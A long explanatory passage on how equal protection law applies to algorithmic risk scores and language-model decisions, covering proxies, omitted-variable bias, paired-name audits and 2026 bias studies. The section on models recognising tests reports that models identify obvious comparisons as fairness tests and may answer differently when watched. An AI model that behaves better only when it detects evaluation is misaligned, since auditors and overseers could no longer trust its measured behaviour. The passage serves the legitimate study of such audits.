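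Some scholars have nonetheless defended using race as an input. J.C. Oleson argued that a risk score could treat race as one "plus factor" among many, as university admissions offices then did. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina removed most of the support for that argument.

Including race may not improve a system's predictions much. Researchers who built a tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients found that leaving race out made only a trivial difference to its accuracy. Researchers working on a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reported a similar result. This could be because race has little connection with the outcome, or because the other inputs already carry most of the same information.

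### Sex in a sentencing score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted sex as an input to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing his high-risk COMPAS rating among other factors. Loomis argued that taking his sex into account violated his right to due process.

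The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It concluded that using sex to improve accuracy served both defendants and the justice system, and was not discriminatory. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. But it barred judges from using the COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required sentencing reports that include the score to warn of its limitations.

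*Loomis* is weak authority for using sex as an input elsewhere because, as the court noted, Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim. On the claim he did bring, he had to prove that the judge had relied on an improper factor. In an equal protection case, the state would have had to justify an explicit classification by sex, and the court would have had to address *Craig*.

The law professor Sonja Starr thinks the state would lose such a case. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argued that the Supreme Court has squarely rejected using group tendencies as a stand-in for individual characteristics. In her view, this rules out using sex in sentencing scores, even though including it would usually lower women's scores. She also objected to inputs such as employment and education because she thought using them amounted to punishing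 people for being poor.

Other scholars read the cases differently. Yang and Dobbie quote John Monahan, who thought a score that used sex would easily survive intermediate scrutiny because preventing violence is plainly important and sex helps predict it. A 2011 draft of the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for state criminal law, similarly permitted sex in risk assessments but disapproved of race.

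The most practical reply to Starr is that leaving sex out would harm women. Suppose that, among people with the same criminal record, 30% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and that four-fifths of these people are men. A model that ignores sex will give everyone in this group a risk of 28%, which is 2 percentage points too low for the men and 8 too high for the women. If the state detains everyone above 25%, it will detain these women, even though only 20% of them reoffend, because the score mostly reflects how often men reoffend.

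This is a real drawback, but the same arithmetic would support using race wherever two racial groups reoffended at different rates, and most people who want to include sex would not accept that. Their case therefore depends on the more lenient legal test for sex as well as on accuracy. *Orr* suggests that a court applying that test would ask whether the state could have got a similar improvement from facts about the individual, such as steady employment or caring for children. A state that had tried this and still found a large difference between men and women would be in a much better position than one that had simply added sex as a variable.

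### When a proxy counts as the trait

If a developer leaves out race and sex, a challenger may argue that using some other input amounts to using one of them. Courts have accepted this argument when the criterion makes no sense except as a way to sort people by the trait.

The classic example of a racial restriction that doesn't mention race comes from *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Oklahoma required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone who had been eligible to vote on January 1, 1866, and their descendants. Few Black Americans could vote in 1866, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited racial restrictions on voting. The Supreme Court could find no reason for choosing a date before the amendment except to avoid its effect, and struck the rule down. The decision rested on the Fifteenth Amendment, so applying it to equal protection requires a modest inference.

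A rule does not classify people by race or sex just because it uses a trait strongly correlated with one of them. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), California's disability insurance program paid workers who were temporarily unable to work, but did not cover normal pregnancy. Everyone the state excluded on this ground was a woman. The Supreme Court still held that the program did not classify by sex, because it divided people into pregnant women and "nonpregnant persons," and the second group included both women and men. The result would have been different if the state had used pregnancy as a pretext for discriminating against women.

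Brennan dissented. He pointed out that the program covered conditions that affect only men, such as prostate disease, and thought that a rule based on a physical condition unique to one sex was plainly a sex classification. Congress adopted something close to his view for employment in 1978, and Title VII has since treated pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination.

The constitutional rule survived, and *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) relied on it. A Tennessee law barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, which is distress from a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex. The law allowed the same drugs for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty. Six justices held that it classified patients by age and medical use, so they applied rational-basis review. Only transgender minors sought the banned treatment, but both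 transgender and other minors could get the drugs for other reasons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a doctor could not apply the law without knowing the patient's sex, since a boy could take testosterone to develop a more typically male body but a patient whose sex at birth was female could not.

These decisions make it hard to challenge a proxy under the Constitution. If the benefits agency's model uses postcode, it doesn't matter much that group B is concentrated in certain postcodes. Other people live there too, and the agency can probably give another reason for the input, such as past fraud rings at particular addresses. A score that estimates an applicant's ethnic origin from their surname would be much closer to *Guinn*, since it is hard to see what else it could contribute to fraud detection. Most proxies in a large model are much less like *Guinn*, because the model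 combines dozens of ordinary inputs and nobody chose any of them as a substitute for race.

Legislators and regulators can restrict a system's inputs directly. A federal housing agency's 2019 proposal would have allowed landlords to screen tenants with algorithms only if the inputs were not "substitutes or close proxies" for protected traits. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 AI bills, several of which restrict inputs. These bills most often restrict the use of race, and sometimes also proxies such as income, education and zip code.

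It is hard to decide which inputs correlated with race a system should leave out. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight risk tools used in American criminal justice. None used race, but their designers followed no consistent principle in choosing what else to exclude. The federal parole commission dropped employment and education from its score because they were "heavily correlated with race." Yet it and the designers of the other seven tools kept criminal history, which is also correlated with race and may partly reflect where police choose to patrol.

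### How leaving out race changes the other weights

A developer might reason that removing race at least prevents the model from using it. In a statistical model this is often false, and a small version of the fraud model shows why. Suppose the agency's records show that the risk of fraud follows this formula:

risk = 0.02 + 0.03X + 0.04R

X is 1 if the applicant has moved house in the past year and 0 otherwise. R is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Moving adds 3 percentage points to the risk, and belonging to group B adds 4. The 4 points may arise because investigators looked harder for fraud in group B, rather than because people in that group commit more of it.

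Group B also moves more often. Of the 10,000 applicants, 4,000 have moved recently, and 35% of them belong to group B. Among the 6,000 who have not moved, the figure is 10%. The difference is 25 points, so on average:

R = 0.10 + 0.25X

Now the developer deletes R and fits the model again. Because X carries some information about R, the model uses X to make up for the missing input. Putting the second formula into the first gives the result:

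risk = 0.02 + 0.03X + 0.04(0.10 + 0.25X) = 0.024 + 0.04X

The weight on moving has risen from 0.03 to 0.04. The extra 0.01 is the effect of group membership (0.04) multiplied by the link between moving and group membership (0.25). Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It disappears if either number is zero, so leaving out race does not change the weight on an input that is unrelated to race, or on any input when race does not help to predict the outcome. If one of the numbers were negative, leaving out race would lower the weight on moving instead.

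The correction seems backwards at first. The developer puts R back in while estimating the weights, so that moving gets its proper weight of 0.03. Then, when scoring applicants, the developer ignores each person's actual group and gives everyone the average value of R, which is 0.2 because group B makes up one-fifth of applicants. The formula becomes:

risk = 0.02 + 0.03X + 0.04(0.2) = 0.028 + 0.03X

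| | Group used openly | Group deleted | Group used in training, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, has not moved | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Group A, has moved | 5.0% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Group B, has not moved | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Group B, has moved | 9.0% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Average score, group A | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Average score, group B | 8.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

In the last two columns, applicants who differ only in their group get the same score. But deleting the group leaves a gap of 1.5 points between the average scores, and the correction reduces it to about 1.1. A gap remains because 70% of group B has moved recently, compared with 32.5% of group A, and moving does predict recorded fraud in this example.

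If the agency investigates everyone with a score above 6%, it would investigate all 4,000 recent movers after deleting the group, but none of them after the correction. If it investigates a fixed number of people instead, the correction changes nothing in this small model, because movers still rank above everyone else. In a model with many inputs, the correction would change the ranking, because inputs closely tied to race would lose some weight relative to the others.

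### A test on New York defendants

Yang and Dobbie applied this reasoning to decisions about whether to release people before trial. They started with records of all 1,460,462 arraignments (first court appearances) in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and narrowed them to 264,379 cases involving Black and white men whom judges had released. The outcome was whether the defendant later missed a court date, because that was the only risk New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. About 15% did, and the rate was 6 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

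Their comparison model was based on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool whose designers had left out race, sex, neighborhood and socioeconomic status to make it fair. It still relied on the current charge and criminal history. All of these commonly used inputs were correlated with race in the New York data. For example, Black defendants had an average of 2.3 prior misdemeanor convictions, compared with 1.1 for white defendants. Removing every correlated input would have left the model with no inputs.

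Yang and Dobbie tried two corrections. Their "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm, adapted from work by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, is the method used in the fraud example. Their "minorities-as-whites" algorithm estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. They reasoned that a white defendant's criminal record is less likely to reflect biased policing, so it may be a better guide to what a record predicts. Both methods would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with the commonly used kind of model.

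The second method needs more caution than the first. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example of 100 defendants, Black defendants have an average predicted risk of 64% under the first method and 53% under the second. White defendants have 37% and 20%. But half of all defendants in the example miss court, and the second method's predictions average only about 37%. Part of the reduction comes from using the white group's lower starting point for everyone, which makes the predictions too low overall. A court system that kept its old cutoff would then release more people of both races, and would have to decide whether it wanted to do so.

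Neither correction can repair a biased outcome measure. If the agency's records count fraud only where investigators looked for it, a model trained on those records will have the same bias, however it handles race. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they could observe missed court dates only for defendants whom judges released.

### Is training on race a classification?

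The obvious legal objection is that both corrections use race. The first requires data on the race of everyone in the training set, and the second discards people's records because they are not white. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz write that such a process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination.

Yang and Dobbie reply that the Constitution forbids treating people differently because of race, and that their method prevents this. Race affects the system's weights, but the system doesn't use the race of the person it is scoring. They add that courts do not apply strict scrutiny every time the government takes note of race. A federal court upheld the census questions on race, and an appeals court allowed police to search for a suspect using a description that included race.

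The census comparison only partly supports them. In that case the court distinguished between collecting racial data and using racial classifications to govern. Training a model on race falls between the two, because the data change the scores people receive even though nobody's own race enters the formula. In the fraud example, the correction lowers recent movers' scores and raises everyone else's. It does not classify any applicant by race, but a court might still ask why the agency adopted it. "To remove a statistical error" would be a safer answer than "to reduce the number of flags in group B," which raises the separate question of race-conscious correction.

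When Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020, no court had ruled on how the constitutional rule against racial classification applies to predictive algorithms. They believed nobody was using either of their corrections, although one of their footnotes describes something close to the first. While developing a sentencing tool, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission controlled for race and county when it estimated the weights, then left both out of the score. A cautious developer could at least run the corrected version as a check. If the weights barely change when race is added during training, omitted-variable bias is small and the legal question hardly matters.

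### The argument against judging models by their inputs

Law professor Talia Gillis argues that regulators should stop judging models mainly by their inputs. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), she used real mortgage data to simulate a lender that sets loan prices with machine learning. Excluding race did not stop the model from using information about it, because combinations of other inputs revealed a borrower's race. Excluding the obvious proxies as well did not solve the problem. Limiting the lender to a short list of approved inputs made predictions less accurate, which can hurt borrowers with little conventional credit history whom a model with more inputs might classify as good risks.

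Gillis also found that including a protected trait can reduce the gap between groups. This happens when an input predicts the outcome differently for different groups. If irregular income predicted fraud in group A but not in group B, a model that ignored group membership would flag innocent people in B for having irregular income, an error that a model using group membership could avoid. She concluded that regulators should run a lender's model on a set of test borrowers and look at the prices it produces.

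Gillis's argument is persuasive as an account of how models work, and it suits statutes that allow disparate-impact claims. It fits the Constitution less well, because strict scrutiny applies to an explicit racial classification whatever its results. A government agency that followed her advice and ignored inputs could miss that its system uses race, the fact most likely to lose it a lawsuit. The agency should examine both inputs and outcomes.

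### What an auditor can learn from the inputs

An input review takes little work and can settle some questions. If race is a column in the benefits agency's data, or the code sets a different cutoff for group B, the auditor has found an explicit classification without running any tests. The recruiting software that allegedly rejected women at 55 and men at 60 would have failed such a review. The auditor should also ask the developer to explain each unusual input. If nobody can say what a surname-origin score contributes apart from information about ethnicity, *Guinn* is a reason to remove it.

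Leaving race or sex out of a system's inputs does not prove that the system is neutral. Chien and colleagues note that algorithmic fairness researchers often equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable, but in law it means intentional discrimination, which can also work through proxies. One lawsuit in their collection alleges that State Farm's claims software predicted more fraud among Black homeowners and subjected them to greater scrutiny. Showing that the software had no race variable would not refute that allegation. Nachbar's *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* gives the example of COMPAS, which did not use race but still produced racially different results.

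Language models make it harder to say what the inputs are. Suppose the benefits agency has a model read each applicant's letter explaining a change in income. The agency has deleted the boxes for race and sex, but the letter may mention a pregnancy, a husband, a mosque or a childhood in Guatemala. The applicant's name and way of writing may also hint at race or sex. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing can pick up all of these signals even if nobody listed them as inputs.

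This can happen even with much simpler technology, as it did with an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* recounts the company's discovery in 2015 that its résumé screener was penalizing female applicants. According to Reuters, the system had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain."

Removing names and pronouns from the letters would help, but other details can still reveal an applicant's race or sex, and some of them are relevant to the claim. For example, a pregnancy may be why the applicant's income fell. Telling the model to ignore race and sex is also worth doing, since Fox's failure to do so counted against the government in the humanities grants case, but giving the instruction doesn't prove that the model followed it.

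To measure how much the edited letters still reveal, the auditor can train a second model to predict each applicant's race or sex from them. Predictions no better than chance are fairly reassuring. If the predictions are usually right, the letters still contain the information, but the fraud model may not be using it. Similarly, a human caseworker may see the name on a file, and nobody would call that discrimination without evidence that it affected the decision. To get such evidence about the fraud model, the auditor needs to run paired tests on the letters.

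## How can an audit test whether a model treats people differently by race or sex?

In a paired test of the benefits agency's fraud model, the auditor makes two copies of a real letter about a change in income, one with a name common in group A and the other with a name common in group B. The auditor then runs both copies through the model. If the model flags only one, either the name or chance caused the difference.

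Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and published their results in 2004. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). Later, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

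An employer who received the same résumé twice would become suspicious, so researchers had to vary the résumés and rely on averages. A language model can handle each request separately, so an auditor can submit the same letter under a hundred names.

### Building the pairs

An audit needs several names for each group. If the auditor uses only Emily and Lakisha, a difference in the model's answers might come from something peculiar to one of those names. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews used two names for each combination of race and sex in some medical cases and ten in others.

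The auditor could also state the applicant's race, but developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race, so a name may reveal a bias that an explicit label hides. Young and Matthews therefore tested both names and labels. They cite an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A test that uses names may therefore not show how a model responds to dialect or a photograph.

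Everything else in the two copies has to match, which is hard to achieve. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

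But besides names and pronouns, the versions also differed in words chosen to imitate how people often describe men and women, such as "technical" and "understanding." The researchers then swapped these descriptions between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. With the description held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to the candidate's sex.

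In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a similar problem in their own data. After they reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants on a five-point scale. But in that part of the experiment, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01.

The auditor should also run each letter more than once, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. In one study they cite, a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word, reduces this variation but does not always remove it.

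Finally, the auditor should write down the groups, names, outcome and statistical test before seeing any results. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false positives even if race has no effect on the model's output. If the auditor chooses what to report after seeing the results, they can nearly always select ones that show a disparity or ones that don't.

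### Counting the pairs

Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 letters, makes one pair from each, and gets these results:

| | Model flags the group A version | Model clears the group A version |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the group B version | 60 | 38 |
| Model clears the group B version | 20 | 882 |

The model flags 98 letters under group B names (9.8%) and 80 under group A names (8.0%). The gap is 1.8 percentage points.

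All the evidence about the name's effect comes from the 58 pairs in which the decisions differ, which statisticians call discordant pairs. The 60 letters that the model flags under both names add 60 to each group's total, and the 882 that it clears under both add nothing to either, so neither set changes the gap between the groups. If the model flagged 300 letters under both names instead of 60, both flag rates would be much higher, but the gap would still be 1.8 points.

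If names had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The auditor would expect about 29 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. With b for the pairs flagged only under the group B name and c for those flagged only under the group A name, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (38 − 20)² / (38 + 20) = 324 / 58 = 5.6

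A value this high would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 289/58, or 5.0, and a p-value of about 0.03.

This result holds despite the noise floor. If rerunning an unchanged letter gives a different decision 5% of the time, most of the 58 disagreements could be noise, but noise should produce about as many disagreements in one direction as in the other. The evidence of discrimination is the imbalance between 38 and 20. An auditor who reported only that "5.8% of decisions changed with the name" would exaggerate that evidence.

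The result is still fairly weak. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 3.3 points. If the auditor had planned five comparisons, the simplest correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and this result would no longer be statistically significant. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With 24,000 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 points.

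These calculations assume that every pair comes from a different letter. If the auditor had used 100 letters with ten pairs of names each, a few odd letters could produce most of the imbalance. Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they also analyzed the results with the posting as the unit.

### What the 2026 audits found

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in each pair. The models had to say "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black ones, although two of those nine results would not survive a correction for testing 14 models. Some of the results were:

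| Model | Released | Gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favor of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favor of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favor of Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 other models tested favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

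Vohra and Ravikiran investigated why audits disagree. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

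They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to test whether their method could detect bias. It measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the gaps in the charity study were about that small. A later extension, with 12,000 more places in hiring rankings, was precise enough to rule out a hiring penalty as large as the published one, but the lending and triage results were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

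Young and Matthews tested 17 models, in 24 configurations, on how they would treat patients in pain. Clinicians in the United States tend to undertreat Black and Hispanic patients' pain. The researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same case, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their main study showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Their evidence on opioids was less precise, as a smaller first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They did not preregister either study.

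Recent models therefore seem unlikely to have a large, general bias against Black names, at least on short, tidy tasks like these. An agency still has to test its own system, because the details of the task can change the result.

### Why the results conflict

Two of these hiring audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favored Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested it along with four other models and found an average gap of 0.2 points across the five, with an interval that included zero. The other four models may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different profiles, jobs and prompts.

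The output an audit measures can change which group appears to benefit. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them recommended paying her less. An audit of hiring alone would have found bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

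The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how a model treats candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the advertisement instead of the résumé and tested six small models that anyone can download. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the models' recommendations for women, while words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The size of these effects may not carry over to other systems, because the prompts stated each candidate's race or sex and the models were much smaller than most commercial ones. But an auditor who tests only one advertisement could miss effects that appear with another.

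The order in which candidates are listed can also affect the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the data were too imprecise to establish that it was larger. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, the order effect could look like racial bias, a problem that rotating the order solves.

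### What developers report

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, but these include little testing of this kind that would help a deployer such as the benefits agency.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The correct answer is "unknown" unless the text shows which of them it was. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered all the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those with enough information, and its errors showed almost no bias toward stereotypes.

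This test measures whether a model jumps to stereotyped conclusions. It does not compare decisions about two applicants who differ only in race or sex, and the card's section on bias reports no such comparison. A good score may not predict fair decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but much more bias when models gave advice on salary negotiations.

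The bias chapter of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is less than a page long and consists of a "first-person fairness" evaluation. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) defines this as fairness to the person using the chatbot. That study used a second language model to check whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. This is a kind of paired test, but in a benefits decision the user is the agency, and the applicant is the person it is deciding about.

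Developers cannot test every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that nobody can prescribe one fair outcome for a system with so many uses, but that developers and deployers can each have procedures to follow. The agency knows what its letters look like and what happens after a flag, so it is best placed to run the paired test.

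### Can anyone vary race alone?

The law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the theory behind paired tests in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that race is a social category, and that things like names, neighborhoods and how other people treat someone are part of what it means to belong to it. An experimenter therefore cannot switch a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. In her view, an experiment can identify discrimination only after someone has decided what the category consists of and why it is wrong to treat people in a particular way because of it.

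This is also a practical problem. Suppose a letter from an applicant in group B mentions sending money to relatives abroad. If the auditor changes only the name, the result may be a letter that few people in group A would write. If the auditor also deletes the payments, the two letters describe different finances. The auditor cannot use statistics to decide which comparison is right.

The usual reply is that the paired test shows only that the model responds to a signal of group membership. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that experimenters can study the effect of perceived race because they can change what a decision-maker sees, even though they cannot change a person's race. Keita and colleagues likewise interpret their own results as sensitivity to a combination of cues rather than the isolated effect of race or sex.

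That reply works well when an audit finds that the model responds to names. The agency has no good reason to investigate someone because of their name, whatever race is. The reply is weaker when the audit finds no response, because a model might ignore names and still penalize the payments abroad. An auditor who finds no response to names should report only that, and then consider which other features of the letters to test.

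Names can also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship, so a model that seems to respond to race may be responding to signs of poverty. The legal difference could be large, because courts usually apply only rational-basis review to government distinctions by wealth. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test cannot separate race from class. An auditor can try to separate them by choosing, for each group, some names that people associate with richer families and some that they associate with poorer ones. If the model flags the poorer-sounding names equally often in both groups, class is the likelier explanation. If it flags group B more often among both the richer-sounding and the poorer-sounding names, the agency will find it much harder to blame class.

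### When a model recognizes the test

A model may answer differently when a prompt looks like a test, just as people tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. A request to rank four identical résumés under names that suggest four different races does not look like an ordinary request.

When Vohra and Ravikiran made that request, the models ranked all four candidates equally every time. These ties may reflect the otherwise identical résumés rather than fairness, since the models also tied every time when the four résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. The models described these obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

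The researchers therefore disguised other comparisons by mixing applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. No single prompt contained an obvious racial comparison, but the researchers could still estimate the effect of race across all the prompts. The models' responses never tied these candidates, and only 2% identified the request as a fairness test without being asked.

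How often a model detects a test is hard to measure, however. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised comparisons. They also chose it for 74% of comparisons that involved no demographic difference, so the list itself seems to have prompted the answer.

The auditor can disguise the benefits agency's test by mixing the copied letters into the normal flow of applications, spaced well apart and in the same format as the rest.

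### Testing the process people actually face

A model can also pass a simple test but treat people differently in real use. Keita and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias stopped working when a hiring prompt included realistic details. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

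Audit results can also vary with a model's settings. The reference patient, a White man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its configuration. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that a deployer uses.

The auditor should therefore send each pair of letters through the agency's actual system, with the full prompt, the other data about the applicant and the real threshold for a flag. The auditor should also send some pairs on to the caseworkers, because the caseworkers' review may not remove a gap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that preferred certain races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderately strong.

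### What a positive result means in law

A reliable positive result shows that the system treats people differently because of a signal of race or sex, whether or not anyone intended it. Any conclusion about what that means for an equal protection claim is an inference from the earlier cases, none of which involved a planned paired test of a model.

In *Washington v. Davis*, Justice White argued that Test 21 had treated every applicant alike. The benefits agency could not say this about a model that flags a letter under one name and clears the same letter under another. That evidence would be closer to the evidence in *Yick Wo*, where officials treated similar laundries differently. The audit's comparison would also be more exact, because the auditor knows that the two letters match, whereas the Court had to compare real laundries.

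Finding that a model's decisions change with a person's name would not identify anyone who intended the difference. The developer may not have known about it, and it is hard to say whose intent counts when a model makes the decision. A challenger suing under the Constitution would also have to persuade the court that responding to a name amounts to classifying by race, or prove discriminatory purpose in some other way.

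The overall result also would not prove that race explains any particular flag. In the running example, the model flags 98 letters under group B names, but it flags 60 of those under group A names too. An applicant challenging a flag would do better to have the auditor rerun the flagged letter many times under names from both groups.

A gap in favor of a minority is still different treatment. Strict scrutiny applies whichever group benefits, so an agency could not defend a model like Llama 3.1 8B by pointing out that its bias favors a historically disadvantaged group.

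Even if the test finds no difference, the model may still flag members of group B more often because of where they live. Both copies of a letter have the same postcode, so a model that flags half the applicants from one neighborhood will treat the copies alike, even if nearly everyone who lives there belongs to group B. The auditor can find that effect only by looking at how often the model flags the agency's real applicants in each group.

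## When does a gap between groups' outcomes count as evidence of discrimination?

The benefits agency's model flags 5% of its real applicants in group A and 10% in group B. Since *Washington v. Davis*, a gap like this matters under the Constitution only as evidence of discriminatory purpose. The weight the Supreme Court gives to statistics has varied. In a case about grand juries, it found them strong enough to require an explanation from the state, but within ten years it gave careful statistics very little weight in a death penalty case.

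### Grand jurors in Hidalgo County

A grand jury is a panel of citizens who decide whether to bring criminal charges. In Hidalgo County, Texas, a judge appointed commissioners who picked 15 to 20 names for each panel, largely at their own discretion. One of these grand juries indicted Rodrigo Partida in 1972. After his conviction, he argued that the commissioners had discriminated against Mexican Americans.

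According to the census, 79.1% of the county's residents were Mexican American. Over 11 years, the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, of whom 339 (39%) had Spanish surnames. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court worked out how surprising this would be if the commissioners had drawn names at random:

expected number = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

standard deviation = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

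shortfall = (688 − 339) / 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

The standard deviation measures how far random draws typically fall from the expected number. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that a gap of more than "two or three" standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The probability of a random draw producing a gap of 29 standard deviations is less than 1 in 10^140.

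This ruled out chance, but the shortfall could still have had an innocent cause. Texas suggested that education explained it, because grand jurors had to be literate. Blackmun replied that the judge tested literacy only after the commissioners had chosen the names. Even among residents over 25 with some schooling, 65% were Mexican American, so the gap was still far too large to be due to chance.

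Partida had therefore made a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win unless the other side answers it. He had shown that a recognizable group was substantially underrepresented over a long period. The procedure was also open to abuse, because the commissioners had wide discretion and could easily recognize a Spanish surname. Texas then had to explain the disparity, but it called only the judge to testify, not the commissioners, who knew how they had picked the names. Partida won by five votes to four.

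Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that discrimination was unlikely where Mexican Americans dominated local politics. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican American. Blackmun answered that people sometimes discriminate against members of their own group.

### Death sentences in Georgia

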